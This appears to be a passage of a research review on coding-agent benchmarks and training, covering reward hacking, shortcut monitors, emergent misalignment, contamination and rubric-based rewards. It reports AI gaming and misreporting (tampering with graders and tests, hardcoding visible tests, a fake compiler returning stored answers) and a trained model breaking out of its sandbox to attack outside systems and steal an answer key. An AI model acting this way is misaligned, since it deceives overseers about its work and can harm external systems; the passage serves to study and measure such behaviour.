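- altering the code or data that decides the grade
- skipping required steps and making up their results
- satisfying a superficial check on the output without supplying the content
- writing code that works only for the cases the model can see
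- disrupting the grading to avoid a bad score

*The Verification Horizon* reports how common such behaviour was in rollouts by Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo model on its training tasks. An automated review checked each rollout for seven behaviours, and the Qwen Team compared the pass rates. One rollout can appear in several rows.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate of those rollouts |
|---|---|---|
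| Tailoring the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the patch to suit the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for a fix outside the repository | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |

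Only the two shortcuts that involved finding someone else's fix were associated with above-average success, and then only weakly. The team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. They think these measures made several of the other shortcuts less effective.

A low pass rate in the table does not prove that a shortcut is useless, because models may try shortcuts mainly on hard tasks. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 20 percent of the time and attempts that use a shortcut pass 50 percent of the time. The shortcut's pass rate would be below the overall average of 60 percent, but GRPO would still reinforce the shortcut because it compares only rollouts of the same task.

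The team then added a monitor to the training. It checks the record of each rollout, including commands, network use and edited files, for suspicious patterns, and a match reduces the reward. An AI reviewer regularly reads new rollouts to find shortcuts that the monitor doesn't yet detect, and the team adds these to the list of suspicious patterns. The results below are averages over SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro.

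| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no suspicious behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row, the sum of the other two, is what a leaderboard would normally show. By that measure, the monitor made the model almost 8 points worse, although the share of tasks it solved without a suspected shortcut rose by 20 points. In the unmonitored run, the ordinary pass rate stayed high late in training while the clean pass rate fell sharply.

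The 20-point rise probably overstates the gain in skill. It counts every suspicious pass as a failure, but the unmonitored model could presumably have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut. The team also counted shortcuts with the same kind of monitor it used in training, so a shortcut the monitor cannot recognise would count as a clean pass. An independent review of the passing rollouts would show how much this affects the result.

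### Larger programs and visible tests

A model can also aim to pass tests while it works, without further training. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the task description required.

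Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. According to the paper's abstract, the gap between the two pass rates grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. According to the body, the increase is about 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to any single task.

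The most blatant hack came from an agent asked to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agent produced a "compiler" that only recognised the test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. Training on test results applies the same kind of selection to the model's behaviour.

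Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agents wrote each feature as a separate piece, and the pieces did not fit together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but an agent that tried its best but lacked the skill to design a large program would show the same gap between visible and hidden test results. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits that explanation.

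Adding visible tests of combined features helped in some cases. It reduced the gap on a database task from 35 to 9 points, but increased the gap on the compiler task by 25 points.

### Does reinforcement learning make models cheat more?

SpecBench cannot answer this question because it involved no model training. Thaman's benchmark comes closer by comparing two models that DeepSeek built from the same base. DeepSeek-V3 learned its final behaviour mostly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero learned its own by reinforcement learning. The tasks are multi-step jobs such as processing data and searching logs, and each can be completed without cheating.

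DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). The difference was similar in all four families of tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the two models' final training also differed in ways other than the use of reinforcement learning, and Thaman describes the comparison as observational.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce this result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which Thaman notes Anthropic trained partly with reinforcement learning, took no shortcuts on the study's standard tasks. On harder versions, where an honest solution took about twice as many steps, they took shortcuts in 1.8 and 1.2 percent of cases, respectively, while R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 percent. Tightening the test environment, for instance by restricting access to files used in grading, cut the average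 shortcut rate across all models from 6.5 to 0.8 percent and left the success rate almost unchanged.

### When cheating spreads beyond code

Some researchers worry that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks will misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In November 2025 Anthropic reported this effect in models that learned reward hacking in the company's own coding environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers told the models about loopholes in coding tasks, either in the prompt or through invented documents in their earlier training, and then rewarded them for passing the tests on those tasks. The models then misbehaved in unrelated tests, including by committing sabotage and cooperating with malicious users.

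Outsiders could not check this directly because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute therefore repeated the experiment with four open models and programming-contest problems that had three loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most runs. When the models knew about the loopholes only from documents, both Olmo models learned to use them, but both GPT-OSS models did not.

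The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the document runs that led to hacking, the average misalignment score was between 5.7 and 12.8 percent. Much of that came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which the models failed between 15 and 65 percent of the time. Training on the documents had also raised the score of two models before any reinforcement learning began, an effect Anthropic had not seen. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from reading about reward hacking rather than from doing it.

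In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of coding tasks without the documents, leaving the models to discover the loopholes for themselves. Both models came to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The cheating carried over to some new tasks, but the models showed almost no more misbehaviour on Anthropic's six tests than before training. The same two models do become broadly misaligned when researchers train them to imitate bad examples.

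*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model still appeared aligned where there was no clear grader, or no way to earn a high score by misbehaving.

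### Why the experiments disagree

For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and trained Qwen 3 models on them, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for loopholes.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something that the model has already tried. If a model stumbles on a working hack with probability *p* in each rollout, the chance that a group of *G* rollouts contains at least one is

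1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ

With eight rollouts, the chance that at least one contains the hack is 0.8 percent when *p*, the chance for each rollout, is 0.1 percent, and 34 percent when *p* is 5 percent. A hint in the prompt, a document about loopholes or a loophole that is easy to find raises *p*. Yudelson and Ivanov write that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover hacks without such help, whereas their own models found the first ones fairly easily. A hack has an advantage only if some rollouts in the group fail. The UK team had removed the easy problems from its set, which made such failures more likely.

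The tendency to hack also varies by model. EleutherAI trained models to imitate 13 kinds of hacks and then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt did not mention hacking, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25 percent of the new loopholes, and Qwen 3 32B less than 5 percent. Qwen models can still have the problem, since the monitor flagged about 38 percent of attempts by the unmonitored Qwen-Turbo, which was working on real repositories, where a search may turn up a published fix.

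Whether cheating then spreads seems to depend partly on what the later tests look like. Yudelson and Ivanov's models and Anthropic's later model both misbehaved mainly where they could see or guess how to earn a score. This suggests that they had learned to pursue scores rather than become malicious in general. This explanation fits the UK team's results less well, though the invented documents may partly explain those results. The studies also used different models, tasks and lengths of training, so comparing their results cannot show which factor matters most.

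A better experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without the documents, and with the loopholes open or closed. Researchers would then run each test of wider behaviour twice, once with a visible score and once without. Comparing those two runs matters most for developers, because ordinary alignment tests revealed very little about Anthropic's later model, even though it attacked outside systems when a score was at stake.

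## Do gains carry over to unfamiliar code and tasks?

A model's benchmark score can rise because the model saw the answers in training, because it was trained on very similar tasks, or because it got better at software engineering. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, but they affect how well the model is likely to do on new work.

| Cause of the higher score | New issues in the benchmark's own projects | Similar issues in unfamiliar code | Other kinds of engineering work |
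|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the answers | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Practised on similar tasks | Gain | Most of the gain | Little or no gain |
| Became a better engineer | Gain | Gain | Gain |

Most real gains are probably a mixture, so researchers have tried to estimate how much each cause contributes.

### What models remember

OpenAI first noticed contamination in one of its own models, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests require a new `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1. Django's public release notes describe the change, so the model could have learned about it without seeing the benchmark.

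Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9 to 80.9 percent). Recall could therefore explain a gain of that size, although GPT-5.2 may have worked out some of the missing details from nearby code.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. It could vary its prompts and supply the first words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

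All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about avoiding a database query when a username is missing. It named the right file and function and gave the exact condition that the fix added, `if username is None or password is None`. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment and the four lines below it, which the fix had deleted. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned details of the issue along with the fix.

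Gemini's answer is the hardest to explain without memorisation. The hint given to GPT-5.2 contained half of the condition, and the lines Opus quoted were already in the project's public code before the bug was fixed. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall, and a model that recalls a fix when questioned may not use it when working on the bug. The same procedure found rarer and milder contamination on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference patch.

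In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts showed models a task's ID and revealed the issue piece by piece, looking for details in the replies that the prompt had not contained. For every model, they found clear signs of leakage on more than 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On more than 18 percent, the model recalled part of the patch or the tests.

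In an earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) looked for a less direct sign of familiarity. They gave ten models an issue and the project's name, but no access to the code, and asked which file needed changing.

| Source of the issues | Average of ten models | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 69% |
| Newer issues in the same projects | 50% | 59% |
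| Seven other popular Python projects | 50% | 55% |

These figures come from the paper's chart, which disagrees in places with its text. Some issues mention the file, but the gap remains when the researchers exclude them. Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised particular tasks and have also become biased towards the benchmark's 12 projects. The chart supports only the first conclusion well, because on newer issues the models did no better in those projects than elsewhere. The right file may also be harder to find for the newer issues.

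Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories to find out how much familiarity adds to a pass rate. They renamed files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), and software translated the names back whenever the agent ran a command. They also reworded the issues, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Points lost |
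|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its score probably fell more than it would have on the full benchmark. Of the individual changes, renaming reduced performance the most, while rewording the issue had little or no effect. The agents spent most of their extra steps navigating the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and submitted the same patch.

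The models kept roughly three quarters or more of their original pass rates. Recall may still explain some of the remaining passes, because a model can recognise a reworded issue. The disguise may also make tasks harder in itself, since `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for a set of database queries and might slow down an engineer who had never seen Django. To test for this effect, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 of them with or without the disguise. This is a weak check, because even a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks.

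Remembering code does not guarantee success either. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to rebuild public projects from a specification. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 tasks on which more than half of the 12-token sequences in their code (a token is a short unit of text) also appeared in the original. Even this much overlap was far from a guarantee that the agent had solved the task. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, points out that a model may remember a patch but apply it in the wrong place.

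Developers now acknowledge the problem in their announcements. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes OpenAI's note on GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score: "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic's notes on Claude Opus 4.7 say that its checks flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Ganhotra wants developers to publish a second score whenever part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest. He wants the same standard applied to companies' internal benchmarks, since outsiders can't check those scores.

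### Practice aimed at the test

Training can also prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it any of the answers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, described how this might happen in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025. He wanted to explain why models do so well on hard evaluations but have much less economic impact than their results suggest. He gave the example of a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

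Developers pre-train a model on nearly all the text they have, but for reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to build. Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps without meaning to, because they want good results when they release the model. If models are also poor at applying what they learn to new situations, they would score well on evaluations but do disappointing work. Patel responded that this would amount to reward hacking by the human researchers.

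Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like a more extreme version of the first.

The comparison depends on a simple relationship:

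contest result = general ability + benefit of practice

If two students get similar test results, the one who benefited less from practice must have more general ability. Practice makes the result weaker evidence of ability, even if it does no harm. Similarly, two models with equal scores may differ in ability if one laboratory trained its model more heavily for the benchmark.

The students illustrate Sutskever's account but are not evidence for it. Google's finding about programming contests would have supported the account, but it did not hold up. Sutskever presented the account as a possible explanation, and he also suggested, less seriously, that reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded.

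A benchmark's choice of languages, tasks and harness could influence how models are trained. A laboratory that wants a higher score on SWE-bench Verified, where most of the tasks are quick fixes in Python, has more reason to collect short Python bug reports with tests than Kotlin refactoring tasks. Since the harness also affects the score, the laboratory benefits from training the model in the harness used for the published result.

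*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) is a public example of training on tasks that closely match a benchmark's format. The researchers trained a model on pull requests linked to an issue describing a bug, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. They excluded SWE-bench's projects from the training data, so the model practised the format without getting extra exposure to the answers. Larger laboratories rarely publish their training tasks in this much detail.

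If Sutskever is right, models should do well on new tasks that resemble the benchmark and worse as the language, harness or type of work becomes less familiar. Results on SWE-bench Pro partly fit this. Deng and colleagues report higher success rates in Python and Go than in JavaScript and TypeScript, where some models solved almost nothing. However, the tasks in each language come from different repositories, and some repositories are harder. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if training on bug fixes alone improved a model just as much at unrelated engineering work.

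Patel suggested that developers could either train on a wider range of tasks, including some that reward good judgement, or look for methods that let a model learn more from each type of task. Training on more tasks may work even if Sutskever is right about generalisation, but developers would have to think of everything an engineer does.

### New tasks and private code

Researchers often look for memorisation by testing models on code they are unlikely to have seen. Scores usually fall, but the new tasks may also be harder. In 2025, models that scored above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro requires much larger patches, so even a model that had memorised neither benchmark would probably score lower on it.

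Testing an older model that cannot have seen either set of tasks is one way to separate the two explanations. For example, the older model might solve 30 percent of the old tasks and 20 percent of the new ones, while a recent model solves 75 and 50 percent. Both lose a third of their score, so the new tasks' difficulty could explain the whole drop. If the recent model solved only 35 percent of the new tasks, familiarity with the old ones would more plausibly explain the extra loss.

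SWE-bench Pro includes 276 tasks from 18 startups' private codebases, which are unlikely to have been in any model's training data. The table compares results on these tasks with results on the 731 public ones.

| Model | Public code | Private code | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
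| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

The first two rows are Scale AI's comparison from 2025. Morph, which sells AI coding tools, copied the private scores in the other rows from Deng and colleagues' leaderboard in September 2026. Scale ran those four models in the same harness on both sets.

Every model did worse on private code. GPT-5's drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, while Opus 4.1's is less than two. Scale says the private tasks are harder and measure generalisation more realistically, but the harder they are, the more of the drop could be due to difficulty rather than poor generalisation. Models solve fewer than 10 percent of the tasks in some repositories and more than half in others, so a different set of 18 codebases could easily move the average by several points.

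GPT-5.4 lost 27 percent of its score and Opus 4.6 lost 9 percent. If difficulty were the only cause, the models might be expected to lose similar shares, so the gap hints at a difference in familiarity. But both private scores have a margin of error of about 6 points, and these are the most extreme of only four results. Looking up answers could also contribute, since a model with internet access can find a published fix for a public task but not for a private one.

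Changing the test conditions can shift a score by more than any of these gaps. Deng and colleagues now list GPT-5 at 41.8 percent on the public tasks, up from 23.1. Scale ran some models with a limit of 50 turns and others with 250, which probably explains much of the increase. The new public score is 27 points higher than the old private one, but most of that difference is unrelated to whether the code is private.

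SWE-rebench provides another source of unfamiliar tasks by continually collecting newly posted issues. Chen and colleagues used its March 2026 set to check the disguise. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3 percent of these tasks, almost 30 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified. The disguise had lowered its score on Verified by only 11 points, so harder tasks probably account for much of the difference, unless the disguise left most of the model's familiarity with that benchmark intact.

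In one of the private company tasks in Real-SWE, invoices are going out without tax. The agent has to apply different tax rules to different businesses, consult an outside tax service, and file each sale after payment. A model could fail at this kind of work even if it handles unfamiliar code well. Over eight runs of each task, Specific Labs found success rates of 33.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 16.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI reported almost equal scores for them on DeepSWE. This discrepancy could mean that DeepSWE does not measure something companies need, but Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and repeated runs cannot make up for that.

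DeepSWE is the best evidence here that models do more than remember solutions. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch, so models could not have learned a published fix before the benchmark came out. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the solutions also need about 5.5 times as many lines as those in SWE-bench Pro. Leading models still pass around 70 percent of the tasks. Even if 43.5 percent of those passes were wrong, as the harshest audit found across several models, the leading models would have solved about 40 percent of the tasks. Practice on similar tasks may have helped them, so this result is evidence against memorisation but not against Sutskever's hypothesis.

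### Training on bug fixes, testing on other work

The most direct test of that hypothesis is to train a model on one kind of task and see what else improves. Wei and colleagues did this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They scored each patch from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled the reference patch, without running any tests, and used the score as the reward. A patch in the wrong format received −1. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate examples of code editing, general coding and conversation.

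| Skill (benchmark) | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 79.9 | 73.2 |
| Using software libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, completion) | 29.1 | 29.1 | 24.3 |
| Predicting a program's input (CRUXEval-I) | 60.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 61.9 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Mathematics, exact answer format (MATH) | 63.2 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
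| Mathematics, looser answer format (MATH) | 70.9 | 73.7 | 71.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5 | 86.8 | 85.3 |

Wei and colleagues report improvements on five kinds of task outside the training data, but the gains are uneven. Library use did not improve, and general knowledge hardly changed. The 10.5-point gain in mathematics shrinks to 2.8 points when the grader accepts another common answer format, so most of it came from following formatting instructions.

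The gains in predicting what a program does are much larger. Tracing a program's behaviour helps with fixing bugs, so this looks like a skill that carried over to a related task. That counts against the strongest version of Sutskever's hypothesis, that practice improves only what the model practised. But the copy trained by imitation gained nearly as much on these tests, so reinforcement learning may not be the reason.

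Format also matters on the benchmark itself, where much of the apparent gain in bug fixing came from learning how to submit an edit. Given the right files, the original model wrote correctly formatted edits for 12.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks and solved 5.4 percent. After reinforcement learning, it wrote correctly formatted edits for 95.6 percent and solved 34.8 percent. The imitation copy did about as well on format and solved 29.6 percent.

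Llama 3.3 is obsolete, and most later work rewards models for passing tests, but two experiments from 2026 also suggest that gains shrink on less similar tasks. In the SWE-Gym experiment, training on either the original or the audited tasks helped a small model more on SWE-bench Verified than on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Zhang's models, trained on short Python problems, likewise gained more on held-out problems from the same collection than on another benchmark. These differences are small. Both experiments also measured only code that automated tests can grade, so they do not show whether training a model to fix bugs makes it better at reviewing a colleague's patch or working out what a customer needs.

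Frontier models have improved at a wider range of work, including refactoring and answering questions about codebases. The improvement could be transfer from other training, or developers could have trained the models on those activities directly. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what kinds of tasks the developers used in training.

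## Rewards that measure more than tests

Tests give the same reward to every patch that passes, so developers who want a model to learn anything else need another way to score its work. They can have a language model grade the work, record how users respond to it, or have an agent inspect it. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes all or part of the reward. In rejection sampling, a simpler method, the developer collects many rollouts, keeps those with good scores, and trains the model to imitate them. Rejection sampling gives the model less opportunity to learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, because the model doesn't keep adjusting to the scores.

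*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends keeping tests as the main reward for resolving issues and adding other signals. One reason to keep tests as the main reward is that a learned judge's scores may drift as models change.

### Scoring the steps as well as the patch

Tests check only the final patch. An agent that tries to open files that don't exist, repeats the same command and eventually fixes the bug gets the same reward as one that finds the bug directly. Rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Cursor notes in its announcement of the coding model Composer 2.5, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped.

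Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a rubric to choose better rollouts for a model to imitate:

1. At each step, the model proposes three or five possible next actions.
2. A judge model reads the issue, the history so far, the reference patch and the rubric.
3. The judge gives each action 0 to 4 points on four criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, drawing on what the agent has already learned, and avoiding errors. Each criterion counts for a quarter of the total.
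4. The agent carries out the action with the highest total, and the process repeats.
5. When the rollout ends, the tests run. The rollout joins the training set only if it passes.

In a second version, the judge compares sequences of five or seven actions, along with their results. Sequences are easier to tell apart than single actions, but a bad habit can continue until the next comparison.

The researchers trained a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 rollouts from each method and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

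| How the training rollouts were chosen | Pass rate | Attempts with an avoidable error | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 36.6% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Tests and rubric, three actions | 39.3% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Tests and rubric, five actions | 42.6% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Tests and rubric, stretches of seven | 40.2% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
| Tests and rubric, stretches of five | 40.5% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

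The model had scored 28.0 percent before this training. All four rubric versions scored higher than tests alone, but each model made only one attempt at each of 500 tasks, so a score near 40 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Only the largest gain, 6 points, is close to convincing by itself.

In another experiment, the starting model was stronger than the judge, solving 48.0 percent of the tasks to the judge's 43 percent. Training on rollouts chosen by tests alone lowered the model's score to 46.8 percent, while adding the rubric raised it to 50.6 percent. A weaker judge can therefore be useful, but this one had the reference patch, so some of the gain may come from steering rollouts towards a known answer. The method requires several proposals at every step, and Huang and colleagues say that designing good rubrics is still largely manual. They measured the improvement with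 tests and automatic counts of errors and steps, so a maintainer might not notice any difference in the code.

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, put a rubric into the reward itself. A model writes a separate rubric for each issue, listing the files that probably need changing, the kind of edit to expect and a reasonable number of steps. A judge then gives the finished rollout a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the reward is

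(1 − *γ*)*s* if the patch fails the tests, and *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*s* if it passes,

where *γ* is between ½ and 1. If *γ* is 0.7, failing rollouts earn between 0 and 0.3 and passing ones between 0.7 and 1. A tidy failure can never outrank a pass, but the model can still learn something from a group in which every rollout fails.

After reinforcement learning with tests alone, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 61.1 percent. Trained from the same starting points with the rubric, they scored 38.9 and 63.5 percent and used about 10 percent fewer tokens per issue. Each gain is only slightly larger than the chance error in a single score, although both models improved. Like narrow tests, the rubric may also be unfair to some good repairs, because it lists the expected files and edits, and a repair made elsewhere could lose marks.

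### When the judge sees almost no difference

GRPO can turn a tiny difference between two scores into a large update. Suppose all eight patches in a group pass the tests, and a judge gives three of them 0.51 and the other five 0.50. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77, the same as if the scores had been 1 and 0. If the difference is only noise in the judge's scores, this large update moves the model in an arbitrary direction.

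Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason for leaving out the division. Without it, the advantages in the example would be about +0.006 and −0.004, a hundred times smaller than for scores of 1 and 0.

Cursor needs such precautions because it adds many small rewards to the one for correct code. They cover coding style and communication, and there are penalties for faults such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The model also pays for effort *x*, a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns, according to

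penalty = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

With *k* = 1 and *q* = ½, raising *x* from 0 to 3 adds 2 to the penalty, and so does raising it from 8 to 15. The same amount of extra work therefore adds more to the penalty on an easy task than on a long one. Even with all these rewards, the model developed habits Cursor hadn't planned for, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using no tool except the terminal. Cursor occasionally added rewards to correct such behaviour.

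### Scoring a rollout before it ends

A rubric can also save computing time. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, stopped each training rollout after 40 steps and used a judge's score as the reward, without running any tests. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had written a rubric for each task by comparing earlier rollouts that passed with ones that failed.

A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way resolved 51.6 percent of unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 49.7 percent for a model trained on test verdicts. Its training used 52.7 percent fewer tokens, not counting the earlier rollouts. The reported margins of error, about one percentage point for each score, do not include random variation between training runs.

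The rubric and the tests agreed on which of two rollouts was better in only 60.9 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement is presumably the judge's error, and some arises because the judge has no access to what happens after step 40.

In the other cases, the rubric was not necessarily measuring code quality, because the researchers kept a new rubric only if it agreed better with the test verdicts than the previous one. This process would favour readability only if readable patches also passed more often. In a sample of 1,891 criteria they analysed, only 0.3 percent concerned non-functional risks outside diagnosis, editing and validation.

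### Judging a web page by using it

Tests are a poor guide to whether a web page looks right or is pleasant to use. *The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen Team's first judge for web pages, which scores each page from its source code and screenshots, using a checklist of about 26 items. The items cover functions, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

The team compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 671 tasks and eight models. The judge ranked the models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 depending on which model acted as judge. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual comparisons. Guessing would give 50 percent if there were always a winner, and about 33 percent if a tie counted as a third possible verdict, so this is poor either way. Errors on single pages can average out over hundreds of tasks, which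 is enough for a leaderboard. In training, the judge has to compare a few attempts at the same page, so its low agreement on individual comparisons is more relevant.

Models trained with judges of this kind learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code for the pages' appearance and behaviour. A judge that reads code can give credit for a feature that does not work when someone clicks on it.

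The team's interactive judge tests the page by using it. A planning model reads the page's structure and the checklist, then writes a full list of actions such as clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. A browser carries them out and records what happens, and a judge model scores images from the recording alongside the source code. Planning every action in advance takes less computation than having an agent choose each one after seeing the last result, and it keeps errors from building up. However, the plan can't adapt if a click opens something unexpected.

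With this judge, padding the code adds little reward unless it changes what happens on the screen. In the team's training runs, this judge led to higher test scores than the static judges did, and code length stayed stable. A model could still learn to polish only the parts of a page that the planner usually visits.

The team also used the interactive judge for rejection sampling, keeping the best of four attempts at each task for training. The trained model's score rose from 78 to 84 on an in-house benchmark where people judge the pages. Few studies of these rewards have used human ratings to measure the result. But the team doesn't report a comparison model trained on randomly chosen attempts, so the extra training itself may account for some of the six points. The score also rose from 1509 to 1545 on a second benchmark, QwenWebBench, but this is weaker evidence because the interactive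 judge appears to supply those scores too.

### Learning from users' replies

People who use a coding assistant constantly judge its work but rarely score it. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions in which the company's own engineers worked with an assistant. A language model labelled each reply as positive, negative or neutral about the preceding work, and had to quote the words that justified the label. For example, "The height is still not restricted" counts as negative, and telling the assistant to go ahead with its plan as positive. Excluding opening messages, 76.6 percent of replies were neutral, 20.0 percent were negative and 3.5 percent were positive. Satisfied users usually just moved on to the next request.

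To turn the labels into training, the team calculates a number *r* for each stretch of work that a user judged:

*r* = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

Training minimises −σ(*β*(*r* − *z*)) for work that users liked and −σ(−*β*(*r* − *z*)) for work they disliked, where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, *z* is a running average of *r*, and *β* sets the strength. This makes liked work more probable and disliked work less probable. The model imitates the neutral stretches.

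Compared with a model that imitated everything in the sessions, this approach raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2 to 59.8 percent and on Aone-bench, a private benchmark, from 14.8 to 28.1 percent. In a related experiment, a model trained without the disliked work averaged 37.2 percent on three SWE-bench benchmarks, while one that imitated everything averaged 41.8 percent, presumably because a rejected answer still contains many sensible steps.

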